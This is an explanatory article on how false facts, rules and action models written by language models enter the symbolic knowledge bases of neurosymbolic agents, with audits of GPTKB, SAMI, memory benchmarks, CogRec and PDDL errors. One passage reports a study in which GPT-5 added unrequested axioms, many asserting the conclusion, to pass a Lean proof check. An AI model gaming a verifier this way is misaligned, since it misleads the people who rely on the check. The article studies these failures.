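# Hallucinated facts in the symbolic knowledge bases of neurosymbolic agents

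## What a symbolic knowledge base is and why an agent trusts it

A neurosymbolic agent is a program that joins a neural network, now usually a large language model, to a component that reasons over symbols. The symbolic component works from a knowledge base, which is an explicit collection of facts and rules in a formal language. A logic engine, a planner or a matching algorithm uses these to compute what follows and what to do next. Knowledge-based systems are much older than language models. As *The Logic of Knowledge Bases* (Levesque and Lakemeyer, 2022) explains, their designers supply the knowledge and let the program infer the rest, instead of programming it for each task.

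The agent is therefore only as reliable as its knowledge base. Language models generate false statements as fluently as true ones. An agent commits a statement when it writes it into the knowledge base, where later reasoning may use it as a premise. If the statement is false, the symbolic component ordinarily cannot distinguish it from entries that a person typed in. Its conclusions can then follow logically from the knowledge base and still be wrong. This happens without an attacker; deliberate poisoning of a knowledge base is a different problem.

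### Facts, rules and constraints

An entry is one item in the knowledge base. The simplest kind is a fact, which names a relation and the things that stand in it. A rule is a conditional statement with variables, so that one rule covers any number of cases. A constraint forbids a combination of facts. The following store, constructed for illustration and not taken from any clinical system, has all of them:

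```
allergic(ana, penicillins).
prescribed(ana, amoxicillin).

may_give(P,D) :- prescribed(P,D), in_class(D,C), not allergic(P,C).

:- in_class(D,C1), in_class(D,C2), C1 != C2.
```

The notation comes from logic programming languages, of which Prolog is the best known. Capital letters stand for variables, `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The rule permits giving drug D to patient P if P has a prescription for D, D belongs to some class C, and P is not allergic to C. The last line has nothing to the left of the "if", which makes it a constraint that no drug may have two different classes.

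The reasoner is the program that applies the rules. To decide whether `may_give(ana, amoxicillin)` holds, it substitutes `ana` for P and `amoxicillin` for D, then checks each condition in turn against the store. The store contains the prescription, but it has no class for amoxicillin, which the next condition needs, so the search fails and the reasoner concludes nothing. If a pharmacist then adds the correct fact, `in_class(amoxicillin, penicillins)`, the search gets one step further and fails at the allergy condition, so Ana does not get the drug in either case.

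A successful search produces a derived conclusion, which has the same standing as a fact someone entered by hand. Other rules can then use it as a premise.

### The closed-world assumption

The condition `not allergic(P,C)` relies on the large assumption that the store accounts for every allergy a patient has. The store has no entries for allergies that Ana does not have, and hardly any real store would, so the reasoner infers negative facts from missing entries. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) formally sets out this convention, under which a reasoner that cannot prove a positive fact takes its negation as true. For example, if no entry in an airline database connects Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103, one concludes that the flight does not go there.

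Without this closed-world assumption, ordinary logic treats anything unrecorded as unknown. Reiter illustrated the difference with a table showing which of four teachers teach which of three students. If asked who does not teach student B, an open-world reasoner returns nobody, because a missing entry proves nothing. A closed-world reasoner returns the two teachers who have no entry with B, as a person would expect. One could instead record all the negative facts, but in most domains they far outnumber the positive ones.

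Reiter stated that we can use the convention only if our knowledge of the domain has no gaps. If we do not know whether a certain teacher teaches a certain student, we may not use it. He thought that most applications met this condition. A flight timetable probably does, but a list of allergies often has gaps, and we have even less reason to assume that a store is complete when a language model fills it piece by piece.

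Reiter showed that the closed-world assumption can produce contradictions. If a store contains only "a or b has property P", the reasoner can't prove either half, so it treats both as false, which contradicts the entry. In classical logic, the rule for `may_give` above has the same form, because for a prescribed drug of known class it is equivalent to "the patient may have the drug or is allergic to its class". Logic programming avoids this contradiction by giving rules a direction. The reasoner first works out which allergies it can prove and only then uses the failures to decide on permissions, so "not" means "not provable".

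Reiter proved that purely negative clauses never change the closed-world answers of a consistent store in which no clause has more than one positive part. The store here falls outside his theorem, but its one-class constraint behaves the same way. Unlike a rule, the constraint neither adds nor blocks conclusions as long as no two classes clash, though it can expose a clash when there is one.

### Why designers add a language model

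Someone has to supply the class of amoxicillin and of every other drug. This work held symbolic systems back for decades, and researchers call it the knowledge bottleneck. In *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026) describe the resources behind their agent design, OntoAgent. These are an ontology (a structured catalogue) of about 9,000 concepts, which took three decades to build, and a lexicon of about 30,000 word senses. Cyc, a hand-written store of common-sense knowledge, cost an estimated $120 million in total, or $2 to $6 per statement.

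Extracting facts from a language model costs far less. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *GPTKB v1.5* that they extracted 100 million triples (simple facts of the form subject, relation, object) from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 18 days for $14,136. That is about 0.014 cents per triple, less than a ten-thousandth of the lower estimate for Cyc. The comparison somewhat favors the model, since a statement in Cyc can be a general rule and a triple cannot, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

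Nirenburg and colleagues use a model more sparingly. When their language analyser detects a word or sense that the lexicon lacks, Claude 4.5 proposes an entry for it using the existing ontology. The system acquired nine lexicon entries and two new concepts from a short text on changing a fuse aboard ship, and all of them passed automatic checks against the ontology. The researchers present the experiment as a test of viability and have not measured accuracy at scale.

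### What counts as a hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. In machine translation, the word referred to output unrelated to the source text. In summarization, even a true sentence counted as a hallucination if the document did not support it. The word is now used loosely for fluent text that is factually wrong. The paper proposes making the standard of truth explicit by naming a reference, which may be the real world, a document or a database, and a policy for deciding which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that reference and policy. A claim that the reference cannot settle counts as unknown, not as a hallucination.

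A slightly broader definition of hallucination makes sense for a knowledge base. A hallucinated entry is one that came from a language model and is either false or unsupported by the source it is attributed to. If a model reads Ana's chart and outputs an allergy that the chart does not mention, the entry is defective even if Ana later turns out to have the allergy.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer two explanations for such statements in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. One explanation is that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so training towards high scores rewards guessing. The other is statistical and applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model fresh from its initial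 training should get at least about as large a share of these facts wrong as the share that appeared only once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared only once, it should get at least about 20 percent wrong. On this account, the danger lies mostly with obscure facts. A current model would almost certainly get the class of amoxicillin right; the example uses a familiar drug so that the error is easy to see.

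*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) draws another distinction. Knowledge-based hallucinations lack factual support or conflict with the world, while logic-based ones occur when the model reasons badly from what it has. An agent that leaves its inferences to a logic engine avoids most bad reasoning, but it still reasons from any false premises it holds.

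### A valid conclusion from a false fact

Suppose the agent queries its model for the missing class, and the model outputs that amoxicillin is a macrolide. Macrolides are a different family of antibiotics, which includes erythromycin. The agent commits `in_class(amoxicillin, macrolides)`, and the reasoner tries the rule again. Ana has the prescription, and amoxicillin now has a class. The reasoner finds no entry for `allergic(ana, macrolides)`, so under the closed-world assumption it concludes that she isn't allergic to macrolides. Every condition holds, and the reasoner derives `may_give(ana, amoxicillin)`. The constraint is satisfied because amoxicillin has exactly one class on record.

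Before the false fact entered the store, the reasoner concluded nothing, which was safe because of how the rule is written. Other rules may not be safe when a fact is missing. If the designer had permitted every prescribed drug with no allergy conflict recorded in the store, the missing class alone would have led the reasoner to permit the amoxicillin.

The reasoner made no mistake in any of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains that an argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Validity therefore guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true. Classical logic assigns each statement one of two values, true or false, with no third value for statements the model seemed fairly sure of, so entering a statement as a premise means treating it as true.

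Doubt can pass through a valid argument in a calculable way, if someone keeps track of it. Call the uncertainty of a statement one minus its probability. The encyclopedia gives a theorem, first established by Patrick Suppes and developed by Ernest Adams, that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises:

U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + … + U(premise n)

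The permission to give Ana the drug rests on four premises: the prescription, the drug's class, the assumed absence of an allergy, and the rule itself. If each premise has one chance in eleven of being false, the conclusion may have as many as four chances in eleven of being false. A classical reasoner doesn't calculate this probability, and it outputs `may_give(ana, amoxicillin)` whether the class came from a pharmacopoeia or from a guess. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems that do use probabilities, DeepProbLog and Scallop, in which a neural network can supply a fact together with a probability.

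### False claims and faulty translations

The entry `in_class(amoxicillin, macrolides)` accurately translates the sentence "amoxicillin is a macrolide", but the sentence is false. An entry can also be wrong because the model mistranslates a true sentence. For example, a chart might correctly record Ana's allergy to penicillins, but the model writes `allergic(ana, penicillin)`, in the singular. Any human reader would accept the entry, but the reasoner treats `penicillin` and `penicillins` as unrelated names. Even with the correct class for amoxicillin in the store, it looks for `allergic(ana, penicillins)`, finds nothing, and permits the drug. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) describes the same problem with `like` and `likes`, which a solver treats as separate relations. It also describes models dropping quantifiers ("all", "some") and making up premises.

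Translation errors that break the grammar of the formal language are easy to catch. The errors that matter here, such as a wrong quantifier or relation, produce a well-formed statement with the wrong meaning. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) notes that standard parsers and theorem provers cannot detect such errors automatically.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looks for both mistranslated and invented premises. The researchers gave two 2025 models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, 303 logic problems in English to turn into axioms and proofs for Lean 4, a program that checks proofs mechanically. When a model wrote the axioms and proof together, unfaithful axioms were uncommon among the cases the researchers flagged. When they locked the axioms before asking for the proof, GPT-5 added new axioms in 107 cases over three runs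 of the problem set, and more than half of these asserted the conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms. It mistranslated premises instead, and its output remained internally consistent. In one problem, a question about a design *by* Max became a statement about a design that Max adores, and a second language model used as a judge missed the change. Comparing the axioms before and after the proof exposes any that were added, but a mistranslated axiom can be found only by comparing it with the original sentence.

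### The agents concerned

False entries can get into the stores of several kinds of agent in this way. Knowledge-graph agents hold their facts as triples in a network of entities and relations, which they query or follow from link to link. Cognitive architectures, such as Soar, ACT-R and OntoAgent, are general designs for an agent's memory and decision-making. In Soar, the entries include production rules, which fire when their conditions match the current situation. Belief-desire-intention agents keep their beliefs separate from the states they want to bring about and the plans they have adopted. In the standard design, described in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025), a belief revision function checks new information for logical conflict with existing beliefs. Amoxicillin's false class would pass this check because nothing in the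 store contradicts it. Planners search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, using an action model that lists what must hold before each action and what changes after it. If `may_give` is the precondition for administering a drug, the false class puts a dose of amoxicillin into Ana's treatment plan.

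## How a model's statement becomes a stored fact, and how often it is false

In the amoxicillin example, the agent asked its model for a missing fact and stored the wrong answer. Agents also get entries by giving a model something to read, such as a chart, a forum post or a conversation. In both cases, the model produces a statement, software turns it into symbols, a matching step works out which known people and things the names refer to, and the agent writes the result into the store. Rules and action models go through the same steps, with added difficulties.

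### From a sentence to an entry

Suppose Ana's chart contains the line "Mother recalls a rash after penicillin around age four, never tested". A model that has to list her allergies might well output "Ana is allergic to penicillin". That summary is fair for many purposes, but it makes a stronger claim than the chart because it presents a mother's memory as a diagnosis and omits Ana's age and the lack of testing. A doctor who doubted the summary could reread the chart, but the reasoner has access only to the stored entry.

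When a model answers from its training, there is no source text to reread. A well-documented example is GPTKB 2.0, a store of 38.4 million triples that came entirely from OpenAI models. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) print their prompts in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*. They give the model an entity's name and a short description, and ask for the facts it knows as a list of triples. They tell it to expect 25 to 50 facts or more for a very popular subject and perhaps 5 or 10 for a less popular one, and to return an empty list if it does not know the subject at all.

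The format has fields for subject, predicate and object, but none for confidence. The model can decline a whole subject, but if it is unsure of a single fact, it must either omit that fact or state it with the same certainty as the rest. The suggested numbers may also encourage guessing, although Hu and colleagues did not test this. They compared three models by hand. GPT-5.1 gave a median of 47 facts per entity, of which 83.5 percent were true. The much smaller GPT-5-nano gave 8, of which 86.5 percent were true. GPT-5-mini was the least accurate, with 33 facts, of which 70.5 percent were true. The researchers chose GPT-5.1 for its coverage.

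The next step turns the statement into symbols. A triple has room for two things and one relation, so any other information has to be fitted into one of those three parts or dropped. The distance from Chemnitz to Dresden involves two cities and a number, and it became `(Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km)`. This triple works for looking up that one distance, but a general rule about distances between cities cannot use it because Dresden is part of the relation's name.

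Dates and context often disappear at this point or just before it. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, gives the example of a user who has become fascinated by parrots and is reconsidering an earlier dislike of them. The memory system stores "Dislikes parrots", which used to be true. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) lists similar errors by several memory agents. One stored Voltaire among 17th-century writers after reading a passage that placed him in the 18th century. Another stored labelled sample commands, such as "add new email to contacts", as things the user had done on 10 January 2024.

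GPTKB v1.5, the predecessor of GPTKB 2.0, used constrained decoding, which blocks any output that departs from the required format. This guarantees that triples are well-formed, but they can still be false.

Designers can keep some of the information that would otherwise be lost. In *MemReader*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) instruct one of their models to convert "yesterday" into a calendar date using the message's timestamp, replace pronouns with names, and write "exact date unclear" when the date is uncertain. Their system stores memories as text, so a person or another language model can take the warning into account. A logic engine would need the warning in a separate field, along with rules that use it.

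### Matching names to things

The system must then decide what each name refers to. The simplest method uses the name itself as the identifier, so the city of Munich and the film *Munich* become one entity with the properties of both. When Hu and colleagues ran this method as a baseline, it listed 365 entities as members of the Eurozone. Their own matching step listed 30, while the Eurozone actually has 21 member countries. They attribute the remaining excess to the difficulty of separating countries from their governments.

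The matching step gives each entity a number and a one-sentence description. For each new name, a program retrieves the five entities with the most similar names and passes them to GPT-5-mini, along with the triple that contained the new name. GPT-5-mini picks one of the five, "none of the above" or "unsure". If it picks "none of the above", GPT-5.1 writes a description of the new entity, and GPT-5-mini compares this with existing entities that have exactly the same name. This second comparison matters for names like "Faculty of Law", which 309 entities in the store share.

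In hand checks, 98 of 100 merges between identical names were correct, as were 91 of 100 between different names. A wrong merge can make a true statement false. For example, the model produced a triple in which Eleonora Gonzaga influenced her son Guidobaldo II della Rovere, Duke of Urbino. The matching step linked her name to a different Eleonora Gonzaga, who married the Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II in 1622, about seventy years after the duke's mother died. Checking the model's original statement would not have revealed this error, because that statement was true.

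Matching errors can also recur. When the system matches a new name to an existing entity, it adds that name to the entity's aliases, and later searches can find the entity under it. With relations, once a name is in the store, the system assigns every later use of that name to the same relation without checking again. Hand checks found that 89 percent of merges between relations and 87 percent of merges between classes (types of thing, such as "film") were correct.

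After collecting all the triples for GPTKB v1.5, its builders merged relations with similar-looking names. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, found that this had merged `founder` with `founder of`. These relations run in opposite directions, so a reasoner using the merged relation could not distinguish the founder from the company.

The last step is the commit, which in GPTKB 2.0 stores a triple as six fields that hold the identifiers and labels of its subject, relation and object. There is no field for a date, a degree of confidence or a supporting source, and Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB 2.0*, list the lack of references among their limitations. According to the paper, visitors to the project's website can see the triple that introduced an entity's name and the candidates that the matching step considered. This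 helps to find a bad merge, but it is not evidence that the triple was true.

A committed entry also affects what the system collects next. The system later queries the model about each new entity and includes the entity's generated description in the prompt. If the description is wrong, the model will probably supply facts about the wrong entity.

### SAMI

SAMI is a social agent that introduces students who have something in common on the discussion forums of Georgia Tech's online master's program in computer science. It has served more than 11,000 users over ten semesters. Kim, Islam and Goel (2026) describe how it works in *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents*. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, classifies each student's forum post. If the post is an introduction, the model extracts the student's hobbies, locations and academic interests. SAMI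 stores these in a knowledge graph, and a matching algorithm searches the graph for students with shared attributes. The model then writes a message recommending those students.

The matching algorithm does not have access to the post. If the graph places a student in Atlanta, the algorithm correctly searches for other students in Atlanta, whether or not the post supports that location.

Kim and colleagues sorted 32 issues from the project's GitHub page, where developers track faults and requests. Four of their categories concern the extraction of facts from posts:

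- **Hallucination.** SAMI stored "Atlanta" as a student's main location although the post never mentioned it. Georgia Tech is in Atlanta, so the model may have filled a gap with a likely answer.
- **Omission.** A student mentioned hiking, and SAMI did not store it.
- **Misinterpretation.** SAMI stored New York as the current home of a student who had mentioned it as a former one.
- **User-initiated update.** A student moved from Chicago to Seattle and asked for a change. The model may have made no mistake here, since the old entry could have been true when SAMI committed it.

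The remaining categories concern steps after extraction. SAMI matched students just because they were taking the same course, which was true of everyone in the forum. It also wrote messages that named a shared course missing from the knowledge base or described the wrong student. The developers fixed these problems with ordinary software engineering. The extraction problems remained unsolved, and the researchers attribute them to the language model.

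These issues can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the paper has no count for each category and students can report only what they notice. A student introduced to people in Atlanta may well realize that something is wrong, but one whose hiking is missing from the graph gets no hiking partners and has little reason to suspect an error.

### Repairing SAMI's entries

To deal with the open problems, the team added a repair layer that runs when a student complains. It uses a written model of SAMI's process that lists and describes the agent's tasks. If a student writes "I don't live in New York", the layer extracts the place name and compares the complaint with the task descriptions to find the closest match. If nothing is close enough, it stops. Otherwise it retrieves the student's stored data and original post, and gpt-4o-mini classifies the problem. The layer then looks up the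 repair function for the task, applies it to the knowledge base, and sends the student a step-by-step explanation.

Kim and colleagues tested the layer on 20 cases built from real student data, five for each open category. They injected an error into 15 of them; the five update cases needed none. They also wrote the complaints, keeping them as short as students' complaints tend to be. Each case was worth up to three points, one each for localization (naming the right task and type of error), revision (changing the knowledge base as intended) and a correct and complete explanation.

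| Points earned (5 cases per category) | Localization | Revision | Explanation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Omission | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Misinterpretation | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| User-initiated update | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total (share of 20 cases) | 15 (0.75) | 18 (0.9) | 20 (1.0) | 15 (0.75) |

The layer succeeded completely in 15 of the 20 cases, including all five updates and 10 of the 15 cases with an injected error. It corrected the knowledge base in 13 of the 15 error cases, because it could change the right entry even after misdiagnosing the cause, as it did in two of the five hallucination cases.

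The layer had trouble mainly with short complaints, such as "It's ML for Trading", which gave it little information. With fuller wording, all 20 cases succeeded. The layer also had trouble with complaints about two kinds of entry at once.

The test shows that the layer can usually fix a false entry once somebody has pointed it out, but not how often false entries get into SAMI's graph or how often students spot them. A language model also extracts the correction from a student's text, so the correction can go wrong in the same ways as the original entry. The team planned to deploy the layer in spring 2026 in a course with over 500 students, where it would face real errors and real complaints.

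### Facts from a model's own memory

Estimating an error rate requires a random sample of entries and a standard of truth. The largest body of such evidence comes from the GPTKB project, which extracted 105 million triples from GPT-4o-mini for *GPTKB* (2024) and 100 million from GPT-4.1 for GPTKB v1.5. The builders of v1.5 asked the model for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then recursively about every named entity in the answers, through ten layers. The topics therefore came largely from the model's answers rather than from questions chosen in advance, as in ordinary benchmarks.

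Hu and colleagues automatically checked 1,000 random triples from v1.5 against web searches and found 75.5 percent true, 5 percent plausible and 19.5 percent false. A manual check of 100 triples found 75 percent true and 14 percent false. The rest could not be decided, mostly because part of the triple made no sense.

The later audit by Ghosh and colleagues also put accuracy at 75 percent. They sampled 100 triples from each layer below the first and had another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, judge them using text from the top five web results. They contrast this figure with GPT-4.1's score of 90.2 percent on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The comparison is loose because MMLU is multiple-choice, but it suggests that a high benchmark score is a poor guide to the accuracy of entries that a model writes unaided.

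The auditors also collected 50 triples that they could not verify. In 32 of them (64 percent), the object was wrong but usually related to the right answer. For example, one triple listed William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, but McKinley died in 1901 and had represented the 17th district. Nine more triples had a subject that was nonexistent, ambiguous or very obscure, and nine had a dubious relation, probably because of bad merges. The false class of amoxicillin follows the most common pattern, in which the subject is real, the relation is sensible, and the object is wrong but has the right type, so a type check would not catch the error.

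As the crawl moved away from its starting point, Vannevar Bush, fewer of the entities appeared in Wikidata, the large public knowledge base, but the share of true triples did not fall noticeably. This fits poorly with the theory of Kalai and colleagues that models err mostly on rarely mentioned facts. But distance from the starting point is only a rough measure of obscurity. The model could also give any facts about an obscure person, and it may have given those that appeared most often in its training data.

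The audit contains some evidence that this freedom matters. Marriage is symmetric, but only 16 percent of the `spouse` triples in v1.5 had a counterpart in the other direction. The auditors asked GPT-4.1 for the missing half of 100 one-way triples. It gave the right name in 9 percent of cases, gave no answer in 13 percent, and hallucinated in the rest. The 75 percent figure may therefore be too optimistic for an agent that asks its model to fill a particular gap. Leaving the gap can also cause errors, because under the closed-world assumption the reasoner infers from a missing marriage that the person is unmarried.

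### Why GPTKB 2.0 looks so much better

GPTKB 2.0 appeared in 2026 with far better accuracy figures. One of its authors checked 200 triples by hand and found 94.5 percent true and 2 percent false. According to the construction paper, GPT-5.1 supplied the facts and descriptions, while GPT-5-mini separated names from plain values such as dates and did the matching.

| | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
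| Source of the facts | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| How it identifies an entity | by name | by number, with a description |
| Human check | 75% true, 14% false (100 triples) | 94.5% true, 2% false (200 triples) |
| Automatic check, without descriptions | 75.5% true, 19.5% false | 80.0% true, 7.7% false |
| Automatic check, with descriptions | not applicable | 92.8% true, 0.5% false |

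The share of doubtful facts fell from a quarter to a twentieth between the two versions, but the newer model may not be the main reason. The method, the size of the store and the way of judging facts also changed, and the change in judging alone could account for much of the difference.

Most of the gain depends on descriptions. Hu and colleagues report that 92.8 percent of triples counted as true when an automatic judge saw a description of the subject, but only 80.0 percent when it did not. The human annotators' published examples also include descriptions. A description can legitimately help by identifying the subject, since nobody can verify a fact about "John Martin" without knowing which John Martin it concerns. But GPT-5.1 wrote the descriptions, so they may also lead a judge to accept the model's own account of the subject, a risk that Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

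The measured share of false triples also depends on the judge. In the construction paper, three models rated triples without descriptions. Llama-4-Scout, which worked from fixed search queries, rated 79.9 percent true and 19.9 percent false. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote their own queries, rated 76.2 and 83.9 percent true but under 2 percent false, and rated most of the rest plausible. The 80.0 and 7.7 percent in the table equal the averages of the three judges.

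The closest comparison checks both stores using a Llama model with web results and no descriptions, although the Llama model is different for each store. Version 1.5 scores about 75 percent true and GPTKB 2.0 about 80 percent, with nearly the same share false. This suggests that GPT-5.1 is only somewhat more accurate than GPT-4.1 at this task, and that a good part of the improvement comes from making clear what each triple is about.

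The difference in size probably matters less, because accuracy in v1.5 held steady from layer to layer. Obscurity does have some effect in GPTKB 2.0, where annotators could confirm the existence of 96 percent of a general sample of entities, compared with 90.5 percent of those missing from Wikidata.

The human figure is based on 200 triples, so chance alone gives it a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. A second author rated 100 of the same triples and judged 90 percent true. The two annotators agreed on 90 of the 100.

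Which figure applies to an agent depends on how it uses the store. If its reasoner works with GPTKB's numbered entities, each fact stays attached to the thing it describes, and a figure above 90 percent is reasonable. If a developer copies the triples into another system by name alone, the lower figure is safer to use. Even if only 2 percent are false, GPTKB 2.0 contains about 770,000 false triples. The builders queried the model about roughly a million of the entities and got about 38 triples for each. The first annotator's figures imply that about two of those 38 are not clearly true.

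### Facts extracted from conversation

A model may make fewer errors when it reads a conversation, because it has a source to stick to. The *HaluMem* benchmark tests this on simulated conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users, with 14,948 annotated facts worth remembering. The medium version averages about 160,000 tokens (pieces of words) per user, and the long version adds irrelevant dialogue to reach a million. The tested systems store short texts instead of logical facts, so the scores measure extraction but not the later conversion into symbols.

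Accuracy is the share of stored memories that another language model judged factually correct. In the original results, none of the five systems with a score reached 62 percent on the medium version, and the best score on the long version was 46 percent. Newer systems score higher on the medium version. *TRUSTMEM* reports 67.8 percent. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.0 percent, but only 37.3 percent on the long version. Kang and colleagues report 91 to 96 percent on the medium version for three variants of MemReader, but they used a different judge from the original study.

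A system can have high accuracy simply because it stores very little. In the *TRUSTMEM* comparison, AtomMem had 87.5 percent accuracy but found less than 1 percent of the facts it should have stored. MemReader found 88 to 97 percent of them, so it does not have this problem.

MemReader has a different weakness, which is that it stores most of the false statements the assistant makes. The benchmark plants these statements in the assistant's half of the conversation, where the user neither confirms nor denies them, and measures how many a system ignores. MemReader ignored only 18 to 34 percent, while the systems in the original study ignored 45 to 81 percent. The MemReader paper marks a lower score as better, but Chen and colleagues define a higher score as better.

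The instructions behind MemReader are a likely explanation. The larger model was trained on examples whose prompt included an instruction not to distinguish between the user and the assistant. The smaller model's prompt allows a statement by the assistant only if the user acknowledged or responded to it. The smaller model resisted the planted statements better, at 34 percent against 18 and 19 percent. In a real agent, the assistant is a language model. If the extraction step ignores who is speaking, the assistant can make a false statement in passing and later retrieve it as a fact about the user.

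## Rules and action models written by the model

The false entries described so far were facts, such as the class of amoxicillin or a student's home city. Language models also write rules, and a false rule usually does more damage because it applies to every case that matches its conditions. Suppose a model proposes that patients may have any prescribed drug they have taken before:

```
may_give(P,D) :- prescribed(P,D), taken_before(P,D).
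```

The new rule sounds sensible and often gives the right answer, but it bypasses the old rule's allergy check for every patient and every drug, because the reasoner needs only one successful rule to derive a permission. If Ana's allergy was discovered during an earlier course of amoxicillin, the reasoner now uses the record of that course to permit another. Correcting the class of amoxicillin would not help, because the new rule does not use it.

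A false rule is also harder to find than a false fact. A pharmacist can look up the class of one drug, but checking a rule means searching for exceptions among all the cases it covers, including cases that have not come up yet.

### How CogRec stores a rule

*CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommender agent that acquires rules from a language model while it runs. Its reasoner is the cognitive architecture Soar, whose production rules here propose actions such as selecting a film. If the rules propose several actions and give no grounds for choosing between them, Soar reaches an impasse. Soar normally then creates a subgoal and tries to resolve the impasse with its existing rules (*NL2GenSym*; Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), but CogRec queries the language model DeepSeek-V3 instead.

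The query lists the user's profile, the goal, the candidates and the reason for the impasse, and asks for a definite choice with numbered reasons. In the paper's example, the model recommends *Blade Runner 2049* because the user's history shows a taste for cyberpunk and the film is cyberpunk. A converter parses this reply into two conditions (the user prefers cyberpunk, and the film's genre is cyberpunk) and an action (select the film). Soar's learning mechanism, called chunking, then replaces the particulars with variables. In simplified form, the new rule is:

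```
IF    the user has preference G
AND   candidate I has genre G
THEN  propose selecting I
```

CogRec stores this rule permanently. The model's reply concerned one user and one film, but the rule covers all users, films and genres, so it can be false even if both of the model's reasons were true. The rule may also fail to resolve the next impasse. If a user likes both cyberpunk and westerns, the rule as printed proposes every candidate in either genre, which can produce another tie.

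The paper describes no tests of rules before or after CogRec stores them. CogRec does not compare new rules with users' past choices and has no procedure for removing rules that perform badly. Its main protection is the structured query, which the researchers expect to reduce hallucination by keeping the model focused on the impasse. They did not measure how many of the stored rules were false. CogRec also starts with about 500 rules for each dataset, which the model wrote from about ten prompt templates.

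The recommendations are nevertheless good. On a standard dataset of a million film ratings, the right film was among CogRec's top ten 31.2 percent of the time, compared with 29.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3 alone and 5.1 percent for Soar with about 20 hand-written rules. When the researchers switched off chunking, CogRec performed only slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 alone. The learned rules are evidently useful on average, but many of them could still be false.

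CogRec queries the model less often as it accumulates rules. This makes it more efficient, as Hu, Wang and colleagues note, but it also makes a false rule harder to correct. Once the rule settles a case, the agent no longer reaches an impasse, so it has no reason to query the model about that case again.

NL2GenSym also uses a model to write Soar rules, but it runs them before keeping them. Each test problem is to measure out an exact amount of water with unmarked jugs. A model writes the rules, Soar executes them, and a second model, the critic, reads the record of the run and suggests changes. Given one example and no feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote working rules for 55 of 100 problems and Qwen-Max for 66. With feedback, Qwen-Max succeeded on 91 problems, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded on 86. Removing the critic lowered the success rate by 23 percentage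 points.

A water-jug problem suits this method because a program can check whether a jug holds the right amount, whereas film recommendations have no such clear goal. Even with jugs, the generated rules also define the effects of filling and pouring, so reaching the goal inside Soar is weaker evidence that the rules are correct than reaching it with real water.

### Four errors in an action model

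Planners need a particular kind of rule, the action model. Most researchers write action models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL domain file defines the actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. A textbook example is the blocks world, in which a robot arm moves blocks around on a table. A correct version of its action `pick-up` is:

```
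(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (clear ?b) (on-table ?b) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?b) (not (clear ?b))
               (not (on-table ?b)) (not (arm-empty))))
```

The arm can pick up block `?b` if the block is on the table, nothing is on top of it, and the arm is empty. Afterwards the arm holds the block, and those three conditions are no longer true.

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, give the general definition. A state *s* is a set of facts. An action *a* is applicable in *s* if *s* contains all of its positive preconditions and none of its negative ones. Applying it produces the new state

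s′ = (s \ eff⁻(a)) ∪ eff⁺(a)

To apply an action, the planner updates its description of the world by removing the facts that the action makes false and adding those it makes true. It leaves all other facts unchanged. This description may differ from the world itself. A model that writes an action's definition can make four kinds of error.

If the model omits the precondition `(clear ?b)`, the planner may produce a plan that involves picking up a block with another on top. The action fails when the robot tries it, so this is the easiest error to discover, though the failure can cause damage.

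An extra precondition is much harder to discover. Suppose the model adds `(light ?b)`, wrongly assuming that the arm can lift only light blocks. The planner then never tells the arm to pick up a heavy block. It finds a longer plan or none, and because the robot never tries to lift a heavy block, no failure exposes the false condition. If the problem file does not record weights, the closed-world assumption makes every block count as not light, and the arm never picks up anything.

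Now suppose the model leaves out the effect `(not (arm-empty))`. After the robot picks up block A, the planner still records the arm as empty, so it may plan to pick up block B next. That action fails because the arm is still holding A. The preconditions already require an empty arm, so someone who checks only those will miss the error, which is in the effects of the previous action.

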